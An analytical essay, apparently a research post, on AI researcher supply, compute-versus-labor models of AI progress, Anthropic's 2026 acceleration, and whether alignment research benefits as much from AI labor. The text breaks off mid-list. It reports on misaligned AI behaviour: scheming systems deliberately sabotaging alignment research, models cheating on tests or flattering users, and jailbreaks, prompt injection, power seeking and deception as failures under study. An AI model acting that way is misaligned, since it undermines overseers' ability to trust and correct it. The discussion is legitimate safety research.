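AI work tends to get cheaper quickly, so a shortage of AI researchers might last only months. One commenter argued to Greenblatt that if the few expensive researchers brought costs down within three months, the outcome would be much the same as if AI researchers had been plentiful from the start.

Greenblatt agreed that the shortage would probably be brief, and thought three months or less was plausible. He based his estimate of the growth rate on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that he judged about as capable overall as GPT-4 and roughly 100 times cheaper. OpenAI trained it about a year and a half after GPT-4, so the cost of similar capability had fallen about 20-fold a year. He admitted that he had picked a striking example, but expected this to be more than offset because AI would be speeding up AI research by then, and because the heaviest uses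 of inference would be so wasteful that the first savings would come easily. He therefore thought the number of researcher-equivalents might grow more than 20-fold a year.

As he noted, going from 20,000 researchers to a million takes a full year even at 50-fold growth a year. For scarcity to last only three months, progress would have to be much faster, or scarcity would have to be defined as ending well below a million researchers.

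Greenblatt argued that even a brief shortage matters. When expert-level work gets cheap, the money that used to pay for a few expert-level systems can pay for systems well beyond any expert. A company with a million expert-level AI researchers might therefore also have a small number of substantially superhuman ones, which Greenblatt thought could pose risks of their own. A company that waits for expert labor to become cheap before it starts a large alignment effort may by then be running systems that its experts, human or AI, can't reliably check.

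### Uneven skills

Another commenter objected to counting in human equivalents because it suggests that a model thinks in roughly the way people do and has similar strengths. An AI system could be excellent at running large numbers of experiments but poor at sustained conceptual thinking, so the number of people it replaces would depend on the work.

Greenblatt replied that his estimate concerns systems that at least match top experts at practically everything. Such a system can take over any expert's job, so if the headcount is wrong, it is too low. The commenter answered that uneven abilities would still matter. By the time an AI system is 10% better than people at slow, conceptual work, it might be ten times better at fast work that many copies can share. A company would then organize its research around what the system does best.

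Greenblatt accepted this, and also that a headcount doesn't necessarily make sense for earlier, more uneven systems. Those systems could matter a great deal, because they may speed up AI research long before any system matches experts at every task. The models of late 2026, which fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees, belong in this group.

### The price of a fixed capability

How long AI researchers stay scarce depends on how fast the cost of a given level of skill falls. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) give the most careful estimates in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. This includes the cost of recent models' long reasoning, which a price per token leaves out. They then estimated how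 much cheaper a given score became per year between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that improved on earlier ones in score or cost.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in the cost of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

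The last benchmark is the closest to research work and has the weakest data. Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 price points for it, and their interval is wide enough to include no fall in cost. On GPQA-Diamond, where they had many more price points, costs fell 31-fold a year at the highest level of performance and only 1.7-fold at the lowest. This favors the view that expert-level research will get cheap quickly, since it would start at the highest level of performance.

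They also tried to separate the causes. Among models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps prices near the cost of the chips, costs fell about threefold a year after they removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They attribute this fall to better methods. Epoch's reply to Ord describes some of these, such as training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones and training models to reason more concisely. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get 27% right in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its price per token was higher, but it still cost about a third as much overall.

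In February 2026, Epoch AI roughly estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling five- to tenfold a year. It warned that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so real work may be getting cheaper more slowly. By September, it had raised its estimate to 13-fold a year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman got that figure by tracking the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token limits.

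Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared the list prices of models with equal measured capability and got very different results for the market as a whole. The price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but it didn't fall at all in the last seven months of that period. One version of Zhu's index of the price per completed task rose 36% a year and another fell 38%, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a per-task result, but Zhu withdrew it in November 2026.

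Zhu's per-task figures can't refute the 13-fold fall, because they rely on token counts that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis measured once, in the summer of 2026, and that Zhu applied to every earlier month. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level of performance. A company setting up AI researchers would look for the cheapest way to get the skill it needs, so Emberson and Roodman's measure is more relevant, although it has the weakness of relying on benchmarks.

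If costs fell 13-fold a year and spending stayed constant, Greenblatt's 20,000 researchers would become a million in about 18 months. If costs fell fivefold a year, it would take almost two and a half years. If spending also tripled every year, as OpenAI's recently has, it would take 13 to 17 months. At past rates, the scarcity would last a year or more. It would shrink to three months only if AI's own research sharply accelerated progress.

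### The price of the best results

The price of a fixed capability is a poor guide to how expensive an expert-level AI researcher would be when it first becomes possible. The cost of the best results available at any time is a better guide, and it has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. New achievements keep getting more expensive, even as old ones get cheaper, because the last gains in performance take much more inference. When they held cost constant, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast, although cost made much less difference on the other two benchmarks.

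Greenblatt's argument depends on this pattern. He had in mind an extreme case, in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people can usually solve in minutes. By coincidence, that is also his price for an hour of expert research.

On ordinary technical work, however, AI has so far been far cheaper than people. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 cost customers $1 to $10 for each hour the work would take a person, compared with the $50 or more an hour that an engineer might earn. Gundlach and colleagues report that running all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified now costs thousands of dollars with some models. That is $2 to $20 per problem, which is less than the cost of half an hour of an engineer's time. Both comparisons are somewhat biased toward AI, because they cover the kinds of tasks that models can often complete.

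Costs would have to rise 300-fold to go from $10 per human-hour to Greenblatt's $3,000. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found for growth in the cost of the best results, that would take two to five years from GPT-5's release in 2025. This extrapolation is crude, because the rates are based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and they measure the cost of a fixed test rather than the cost per hour of work. It does suggest that costs could reach Greenblatt's figure on current trends if expert-level systems arrive around 2028 or later. If they arrive sooner, they will probably be cheaper than he assumed.

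### Researchers per chip

All the estimates so far can be compared by dividing the number of researcher-equivalents by the number of H100e that run them. The forecasters didn't publish these ratios, which are simple arithmetic on their inputs. The blogger Milkweed also calculated, in *Compute as People*, that half an hour on an H100 does as much as an hour of expert labor, again on tasks that models already solve.

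| Estimate | Researcher-equivalents per H100e | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for OpenAI in 2025 | about 15 | 7 million ÷ 480,000 |
| AI 2027, for early 2027 | about 15 | 300,000 copies × 20 ÷ 400,000, with no adjustment for quality or working hours |
| Milkweed | about 8 | 2 human-hours per H100-hour × 4 |
| Comparison with the brain | about 0.2 | 100,000 ÷ 480,000 |
| Greenblatt | about 0.003 | $2 per H100-hour ÷ $3,000 per human-hour × 4 |

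The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 5,000. Chip prices and working hours explain little of this difference. Renting an H100 for $4 instead of $2 would only double Greenblatt's ratio, and he counts a copy that runs around the clock as four workers, while Epoch in effect counts it as three.

Almost all of the gap between the estimates comes from their different figures for the computing needed to do an hour of human work. Epoch's estimate implies about 0.2 H100-hours, which costs 40 cents at $2 per H100-hour, while Greenblatt's implies 1,500 H100-hours. Epoch started from the number of tokens GPT-5 uses on tasks it can do. Greenblatt started from a top expert's wage and assumed that AI would cost ten times as much when it first matched the expert. The brain-based figure falls in between because it is based on far more computation per token than GPT-5 uses.

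Epoch and AI 2027 agree partly by luck, because the scenario's larger model and better chips offset each other. The agreement also doesn't last, because AI 2027's projection for the end of 2027 works out to about 50 per H100e.

Epoch's figure and Greenblatt's could both be true of one company in the same year. The company might get top-expert work at ten times the human cost and weaker work at a hundredth of the human cost, or $3 per human-hour, which is within the range for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. At those rates, $15 million an hour would buy either 20,000 top-expert researchers or 20 million weaker ones.

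Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is 1.7 million H100e. Six percent of that would supply about 1.5 million researcher-equivalents at Epoch's rate and about 300 at Greenblatt's. In alignment research, the larger number applies to work that models already do cheaply and reliably, such as routine coding, and the smaller number applies to work that still takes a top expert.

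## Whether AI labor or computing for experiments limits research

AI researchers and their experiments use the same chips, so each H100e that runs another copy of the model is one fewer for experiments. At Epoch's exchange rate, a company with 200,000 H100e for research could run 3 million AI researchers on them, but would have no chips left for experiments. If it used all the chips for experiments instead, its human staff would have to do all the thinking.

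The best division of compute between AI labor and experiments depends on how well thinking can replace testing. A careful researcher may learn as much from three experiments as a careless one learns from thirty, in which case extra labor can replace extra chips. But answering some questions about a neural network requires training it.

### A model of research with two inputs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from the moment when a company has an AI system that can fully replace its human researchers. The number of copies it can run is:

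copies = A × K_inf ÷ c

K_inf is the company's inference compute, c is the compute that one AI researcher needs at the start, and A is the efficiency of the company's algorithms, which starts at 1. If better algorithms double A, the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI researcher. Each copy does the work of one person, so each unit of inference compute does the work of A ÷ c people.

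Total labor, L, is the human staff plus the copies. It combines with experiment compute, K_exp, to produce research effort:

effort = [γ × K_exp^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on experiments, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor can replace experiment compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula simplifies to:

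effort = K_exp^γ × L^(1 − γ)

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a company increases its labor tenfold while its experiment compute stays the same. Research effort rises 4.3-fold if σ is 2, 3.2-fold if σ is 1, and only 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5. In the last case, even unlimited labor could at most double research effort. Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling, because experiment compute eventually limits research.

The speed at which algorithms improve then depends on effort and on how far the algorithms have already come:

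speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × effort^λ

The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty, which means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. The exponent φ is below 1 if each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last, and above 1 if it is easier.

Whitfill and Wu built the model to study whether AI progress could explode while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better algorithms would let more copies of the AI run on the same chips, and those copies would find better algorithms. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. If σ equals 1, progress explodes under the stricter condition that φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, so progress explodes only if φ > 1. But if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could have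 caused an explosion without AI, which they find implausible.

The last result assumes that experiments need as much compute as before when algorithms improve. But a method that trains models with half the compute also halves the compute that many experiments need. If algorithmic progress multiplies effective experiment compute as much as it multiplies copies, the condition becomes φ + λ > 1, whatever the value of σ. This holds only if experiments can stay the same size while the company's best models improve.

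### Estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Each of their 27 observations covers one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so companies should have shifted heavily toward compute if the two inputs replace each other easily. If σ is 1, a tenfold rise in wages relative to compute prices would lead a company to use ten times as much compute per employee, keeping the share of spending on each input constant.

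The companies shifted much more than that. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to labor would raise compute per employee about 380-fold. On this evidence, labor can easily replace experiment compute.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different definition of the second input. Researchers at a leading company want to know what will work on its largest models, so experiments may have to grow as the models do. They therefore replaced experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments large enough to be informative about the best models:

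near-frontier experiments = x × K_exp ÷ K_train

K_train is the compute used for training, and x is how many times smaller than full scale a test can be and still predict the full-scale result. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is enough, x is 1,000. With this definition, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

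The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions because they measure the price of an experiment differently. One uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell while companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if it could replace labor. The other uses the price of an experiment sized to the latest models, which rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

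Whitfill and Wu's standard errors, which allow for mistakes in the data, are large: 0.66 for the raw-compute version and 0.42 for the near-frontier version. Even so, the estimate of σ is above 1 in the raw-compute version and below 1 in the near-frontier version, so the choice of definition matters more than the statistical noise.

The raw-compute version is doubtful. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The near-frontier version, however, has poor data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute, only a press report that OpenAI's was a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Only the headcount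 figures keep the two sides from being identical, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) isn't impressive.

Their headcounts include product and operations staff, and they treat all labor as equal in skill and speed. The data can show what happened when companies hired more people, but no company has had workers who think 30 times as fast. AI researchers might also get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. That would raise x, so a company could get more near-frontier experiments from the same chips even if σ is close to zero.

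### Dividing a fixed budget

The σ = 1 case lies between the two estimates and gives a simple rule for dividing chips. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and a company divides a fixed amount of compute, K, between running them and running experiments. If the share s goes to inference:

effort = [(1 − s) × K]^γ × [A × s × K ÷ c]^(1 − γ)

K, A and c only multiply the result by a constant, so the company needs to maximize (1 − s)^γ × s^(1 − γ). Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives (1 − γ) ÷ s = γ ÷ (1 − s), so:

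s = 1 − γ

The best share of this compute to use for inference equals the exponent on labor. If γ is 0.7, the exponent on labor is 0.3, so the company should use 30% of the compute to run AI researchers and 70% to run their experiments.

In this model, the share of compute the company should devote to AI labor doesn't depend on how much compute each AI researcher uses. Epoch's exchange rate gives over 5,000 times as many researchers per chip as Greenblatt's, but the best share is the same under both. The parallelization penalty doesn't change the share either, because the model applies it to the whole research effort. If the penalty applied only to labor, because AI researchers duplicate each other's thinking while experiments add up normally, the company should devote less compute to labor.

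The rule can also be used in reverse, to calculate γ from a forecast of how a company will divide its compute, if that division is the best one. In AI 2027's forecast, the share of the leading company's compute that runs experiments rises from 14% to 35% during 2027, while the share that runs AI researchers stays at 6%.

| | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute for experiments | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
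| Share for running AI researchers | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Implied exponent on experiments (γ) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Progress multiplier | 4 | 10 | 50 | 2,000 |

Dean calls this division a best guess. He expected experiment compute to become a more important bottleneck as AI took over the labor.

If σ were exactly 1, though, the best division of compute would stay the same however much labor each chip supplied. A company moves chips toward experiments as labor per chip rises only if σ is below 1. In general, the ratio of experiment compute to inference compute is proportional to the exchange rate raised to the power 1 − σ. In AI 2027 this ratio rises 2.5-fold. By the figures in the forecast's summary, tokens per chip rise about fourfold, which would put σ at roughly a third. If each copy's work also became ten times as valuable, σ would be about 0.75. Dean didn't present his forecast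 as an estimate of σ, but it is consistent with experiments being hard to replace.

Growth in the inputs explains little of the 500-fold rise in his progress multipliers. Experiment compute grows about fivefold, and the number of AI copies multiplied by their speed grows at most tenfold, so research effort in Whitfill and Wu's model grows at most tenfold. The rest of the rise has to come from the improving quality of the AI researchers.

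### How researchers see the bottleneck

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, as saying that the program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". At σ = 1 this implies an exponent on compute of 0.70, since 10^0.70 is about 5. That matches AI 2027's figure for early 2027, but the remark was offhand, and Douglas may have meant compute for training as well as for experiments.

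For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies in March 2024 to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This is 900 times the labor, the same amount as in AI 2027's original definition of a superhuman coder. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast.

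If σ is 1 and there is no parallelization penalty, a speedup of 2 from 900 times the labor implies an exponent on labor of 0.10, and a speedup of 20 implies 0.44. The exponent on experiments would be between 0.56 and 0.90, a range that includes AI 2027's values of 0.70 to 0.85. This agreement is only moderately reassuring, because all of these numbers are guesses by people who know each other's arguments.

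Most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Small experiments, however, take little compute, and researchers spend most of their time on them writing code. If coding took almost no time, a company could run far more of them, though it is unclear how much it would learn. One researcher pointed out that some methods work only on large models. Training a model on human ratings of its answers works well with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested the idea only on small models could have abandoned it.

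The researchers disagreed most about whether abundant AI labor could get more out of each experiment. Some thought that good researchers already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Others expected large gains because AI researchers could read the entire literature, watch every run and stop the failing ones early. AI researchers could also catch mistakes that a team might otherwise notice only after finishing an experiment, such as having asked the wrong question. One researcher thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, so a company that got better at picking them could progress much faster with the same chips.

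Forethought's scenario also assumes that the company has enough compute to run the copies on top of its usual supply, which leaves out the trade-off between labor and experiments. For a company with 2,000 researchers, 900 times the labor means 1.8 million researcher-equivalents. Running them would take only 120,000 H100e at Epoch's exchange rate but nearly 700 million at Greenblatt's, several times the world supply that AI 2027 projects for the end of 2027.

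### Whether the first copies are worth running

Inference Magazine draws the stronger conclusion that a company short of compute for experiments should run no copies of an AI researcher until the AI's ideas are better than those of its best human researchers. The magazine argues that these people already have more ideas than they can test, and that chips for AI researchers would have to come out of the experiment budget. An AI whose ideas were no better than theirs would therefore leave fewer chips for experiments without suggesting any that deserved to run first.

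Company spending gives some support to the view that computing for experiments limits research. Experiment clusters cost billions of dollars a year, while a researcher costs between a few hundred thousand dollars and a few million. A sensible company would hire researchers until it had more good ideas than chips to test them, so one would expect compute to be the scarcer input.

But that difference in cost is also the main reply. Whitfill and Wu's ratio suggests that a quarter of the compute OpenAI uses for research and training goes to experiments. If that held for the half of its 1.74 million H100e that it didn't use for inference in 2025, experiments used about 220,000 H100e. If 2,000 researchers shared them equally, each would have 110, which cost about $1.9 million a year at $2 an hour each. At GPT-5's $1 to $10 per human-hour on METR's tasks, a 2,000-hour year of work costs $2,000 to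 $20,000. The company could therefore buy between one and ten years of AI labor by giving up 1% of one researcher's experiments for a year.

In the two-input model with σ equal to 1 and γ equal to 0.7, cutting experiments by 1% reduces research effort by 0.7%, while increasing labor by 1% raises it by 0.3%. To avoid reducing research effort, a company that moves 1% of its experiment chips to AI labor must therefore increase its labor by at least 2.3%. For the company in the example, 2,200 H100e must supply at least 47 researcher-equivalents. They supply 33,000 at Epoch's exchange rate and about 440 using the comparison with the human brain, but only six at Greenblatt's rate.

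The advice to run zero copies is right if AI researchers first become available at Greenblatt's price and the company already has a capable staff. It is far wrong if they cost about what GPT-5 does on METR's tasks. The exchange rate affects whether a company should start using AI labor, but not the best share of compute to give it once AI does nearly all the work.

Besides proposing experiments, researchers write the code, find bugs, make experiments run on fewer chips and interpret the results. An AI system could do much of this work without having better ideas than anyone on the staff. This weakens an objection Inference Magazine could raise, that cheap labor is useless if it only adds mediocre ideas to a long queue. The magazine expects little from automating the coding, because it thinks coding is a small part of the job. But it allows that AI could help considerably by building better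 tests of new models, since researchers often struggle to tell whether a change was an improvement.

### The acceleration at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI labor inside a company. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is three times Epoch's estimate of the leading AI companies' combined staff, and a tenth of the number of AI copies that AI 2027 projected for early 2027.

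Most of the agents' work still depended on people. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, did 26% of research and development under high-level supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this is level 4 on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. No part of the work reached level 5. Anthropic based these ratings on its own records, including staff messages. The ratings describe how people and AI divide the work, so they can't show how much faster it goes.

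To look for the effect on speed, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and it published its findings on November 5, 2026. Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, the rate of improvement had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

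Earlier estimates were lower. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic's later figure for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

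METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. This suggests that AI more than doubled the pace of research on algorithms and data. If half of the earlier progress came from growing compute and half from better methods, and compute kept contributing at its old pace, then progress from better methods had to triple for the overall pace to double. Counting only the 80% that METR attributes to AI, progress from better methods sped up by a factor of 2.6. AI 2027's multiplier of 4 for early 2027 also refers to algorithmic progress, so Anthropic may not be far behind the scenario.

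Staff reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had answered quickly and because individual productivity isn't the same as the company's productivity. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, citing the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions.

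Still, the staff could be right about their own work while the company speeds up much less. With an exponent on labor of 0.3, twelve times the labor gives only 2.1 times the research effort. Other human work can also slow research. Human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June, according to The Decoder. Thomas Kwa of METR has analyzed this kind of limit for code. If programmers spend half their time on other work that AI can't speed up, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding can only double their output.

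METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI performance on these may be improving faster than on other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

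A doubling of speed also falls short of "self-sustaining acceleration", which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines as AI alone being enough to speed up AI progress, without any growth in human labor or compute. Anthropic's compute grew throughout the period, and nobody has tested what would happen to the company's progress if the supply of chips stopped growing.

A twofold or threefold speedup is also too small to determine σ. Suppose AI has given Anthropic twelve times its former research labor, as the staff polls suggest, and has made work on better methods 2.5 times as fast. These numbers fit a model with σ equal to 1 and an exponent on labor of 0.37 as well as one with σ equal to 0.7 and a γ of 0.5. The two models give clearly different speedups only with much more labor. At 900 times the former labor, research would be 12 times as fast if σ is 1 and 4.5 times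 as fast if σ is 0.7. With σ at 0.7, research could never become more than five times as fast without more experiment compute.

METR looked directly for major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of any. But Infobae reports that METR's understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and that METR has no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

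## Whether alignment research gains as much from AI labor as capabilities research

The acceleration METR found at Anthropic was in the abilities of its models, and alignment research may have sped up by more or by less. Jan Wehner, an AI safety researcher, describes two versions of 2030 to show why the difference matters. In one, AI has made capabilities research ten times as fast, but alignment research gets no similar boost until 2032, so powerful systems arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe. In the other, a chip shortage holds back capabilities research while AI helps people solve the main alignment problems in time.

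### How people judge research

The usual reason for expecting alignment research to gain less is that its results are hard to judge. A developer who can tell good work from bad can train an AI system to do more of the good work. In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

Some research has a clear metric. For example, researchers can measure a model's error rate to see immediately whether a new training method made it better at predicting text. Capabilities research has many such metrics, and alignment research has some, such as how often a model agrees with a user who is wrong.

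In most experimental science, researchers judge work by whether the experiment was well designed and whether the interpretation fits the other evidence, rather than by a single number. They can test an interpretation by running more experiments. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging this kind of work, which he says includes a lot of alignment research and parts of capabilities research.

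Some alignment research is conceptual, like philosophy, including overall strategies and accounts of how a future system might cause harm. No experiment can settle whether such work is right, so people can only judge it by thinking and arguing, and experts often disagree for decades. A company that wants an AI system to do this work therefore has little to train it on and no reliable way to tell whether the results are good.

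Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. Models that cheat on coding tests or flatter their users also slow capabilities research, so companies have a commercial reason to solve these problems. AI systems that can do experimental alignment research could also test new ways of judging conceptual work. But he worries that the solutions may come only after AI has greatly accelerated capabilities research, when little time is left to use them.

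Misaligned systems might also do alignment research badly on purpose. A system that secretly pursues its own goals has a motive to avoid being caught, so it might plant errors in its research or hold back its best ideas. It has no obvious motive to do capabilities research badly. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming in this way. If a company had to rely on systems that might be scheming, he would trust them most with experimental work, because people can check it more thoroughly.

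### Wehner's scores for ten research areas

Wehner tried to forecast which areas of research AI will speed up tenfold first. He rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings where AI should help more, then took a weighted average for each area. Averaging his ratings within each group shows where safety and capabilities research differ.

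| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Limited by labor rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
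| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** |

The scores vary a lot within each group. In the next table, AI control means ways of using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Scalable oversight uses AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone. Agent scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

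| Area | Group | Feedback | Labor rather than compute | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
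| AI control | Safety | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

Wehner spent about a week on the project. He skimmed papers, read AI-written reports on the daily work in each area, and counted publications on Google Scholar to estimate how much data each area had. To judge how much each area depends on insight, he had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate ten papers from it. He also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to rate every area on every factor, then averaged their ratings with his own, which he gave 5/3 as much weight. He warns that both the ratings and the weights are very uncertain.

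The two factors with the largest weights nearly cancel out. Better feedback adds 1.18 points to the capabilities average relative to safety, and greater dependence on compute subtracts 1.05. Most of the 1.24-point gap therefore comes from factors with smaller weights, including insight (0.38), scheming (0.34) and commercial incentive (0.30).

The averages tie if the weight on labor versus compute rises from 2.5 to about 5.4, or from 29% to 47% of the total weight. That is a big change, but someone who thinks experiments severely limit capabilities research could defend it. Dropping feedback quality from the model also almost produces a tie, shrinking the gap to 0.08. Wehner's ranking therefore depends on feedback quality mattering about as much as he thinks.

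The averages also count every area equally. Three of the five safety areas score higher than pre-training, which many consider the most important part of capabilities research. On the other hand, a weighted average lets one strength offset a severe weakness. Alignment theory gets 72% of its score from needing so little compute. If nobody can tell good theory from bad, plenty of labor doesn't help much, so even 4.04 may be too high.

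### The case that alignment gains more

The compute factor also supports the opposite view, that alignment research gains more from AI labor than capabilities research does. Much safety research is ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing tests or training a small model to have a known flaw, and these experiments often need few chips. In the two-input model with σ equal to 1, ten times the labor makes research five times as fast if the exponent on labor is 0.7, but only twice as fast if it is 0.3. If the exponent is closer to 0.7 for alignment research and 0.3 for capabilities research, the same AI labor speeds up alignment research much more.

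People who work on alignment often describe labor as the constraint. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. If they are right, AI labor could help alignment even before its ideas are better than those of the best staff. The argument that it would be useless until then assumes that researchers already have more ideas than they have the compute to test.

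But alignment experiments may not stay small. Carlsmith points out that if ordinary pre-training produced scheming models, researchers would have to compare different forms of pre-training, and those experiments could quickly need a lot of compute.

Alignment research may also be limited by something other than compute for experiments or AI labor. Carlsmith allows that even unlimited research at the level of top human experts might not solve the problem, and reports that some people think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters. If progress depends on an insight the field wouldn't recognize, a million AI researchers could produce it along with a million plausible mistakes, and nobody would know which to use. This possibility is hard to test because AI systems can make a lot of progress on measurable problems even when it's unclear how much those problems matter.

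### Trials on measurable alignment problems

In 2026 Anthropic researchers began to test how much alignment research AI agents can do by themselves. Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. People may face a similar problem when supervising systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

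Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents' methods did less well in other settings. The team tried two of them on other subjects, and one worked on both mathematics and coding problems, but the other failed on coding. When the team applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

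In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported a larger trial covering ten kinds of bad behavior:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, where a model complies with a disguised harmful request
- prompt injection, where it obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing
- power seeking
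- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support
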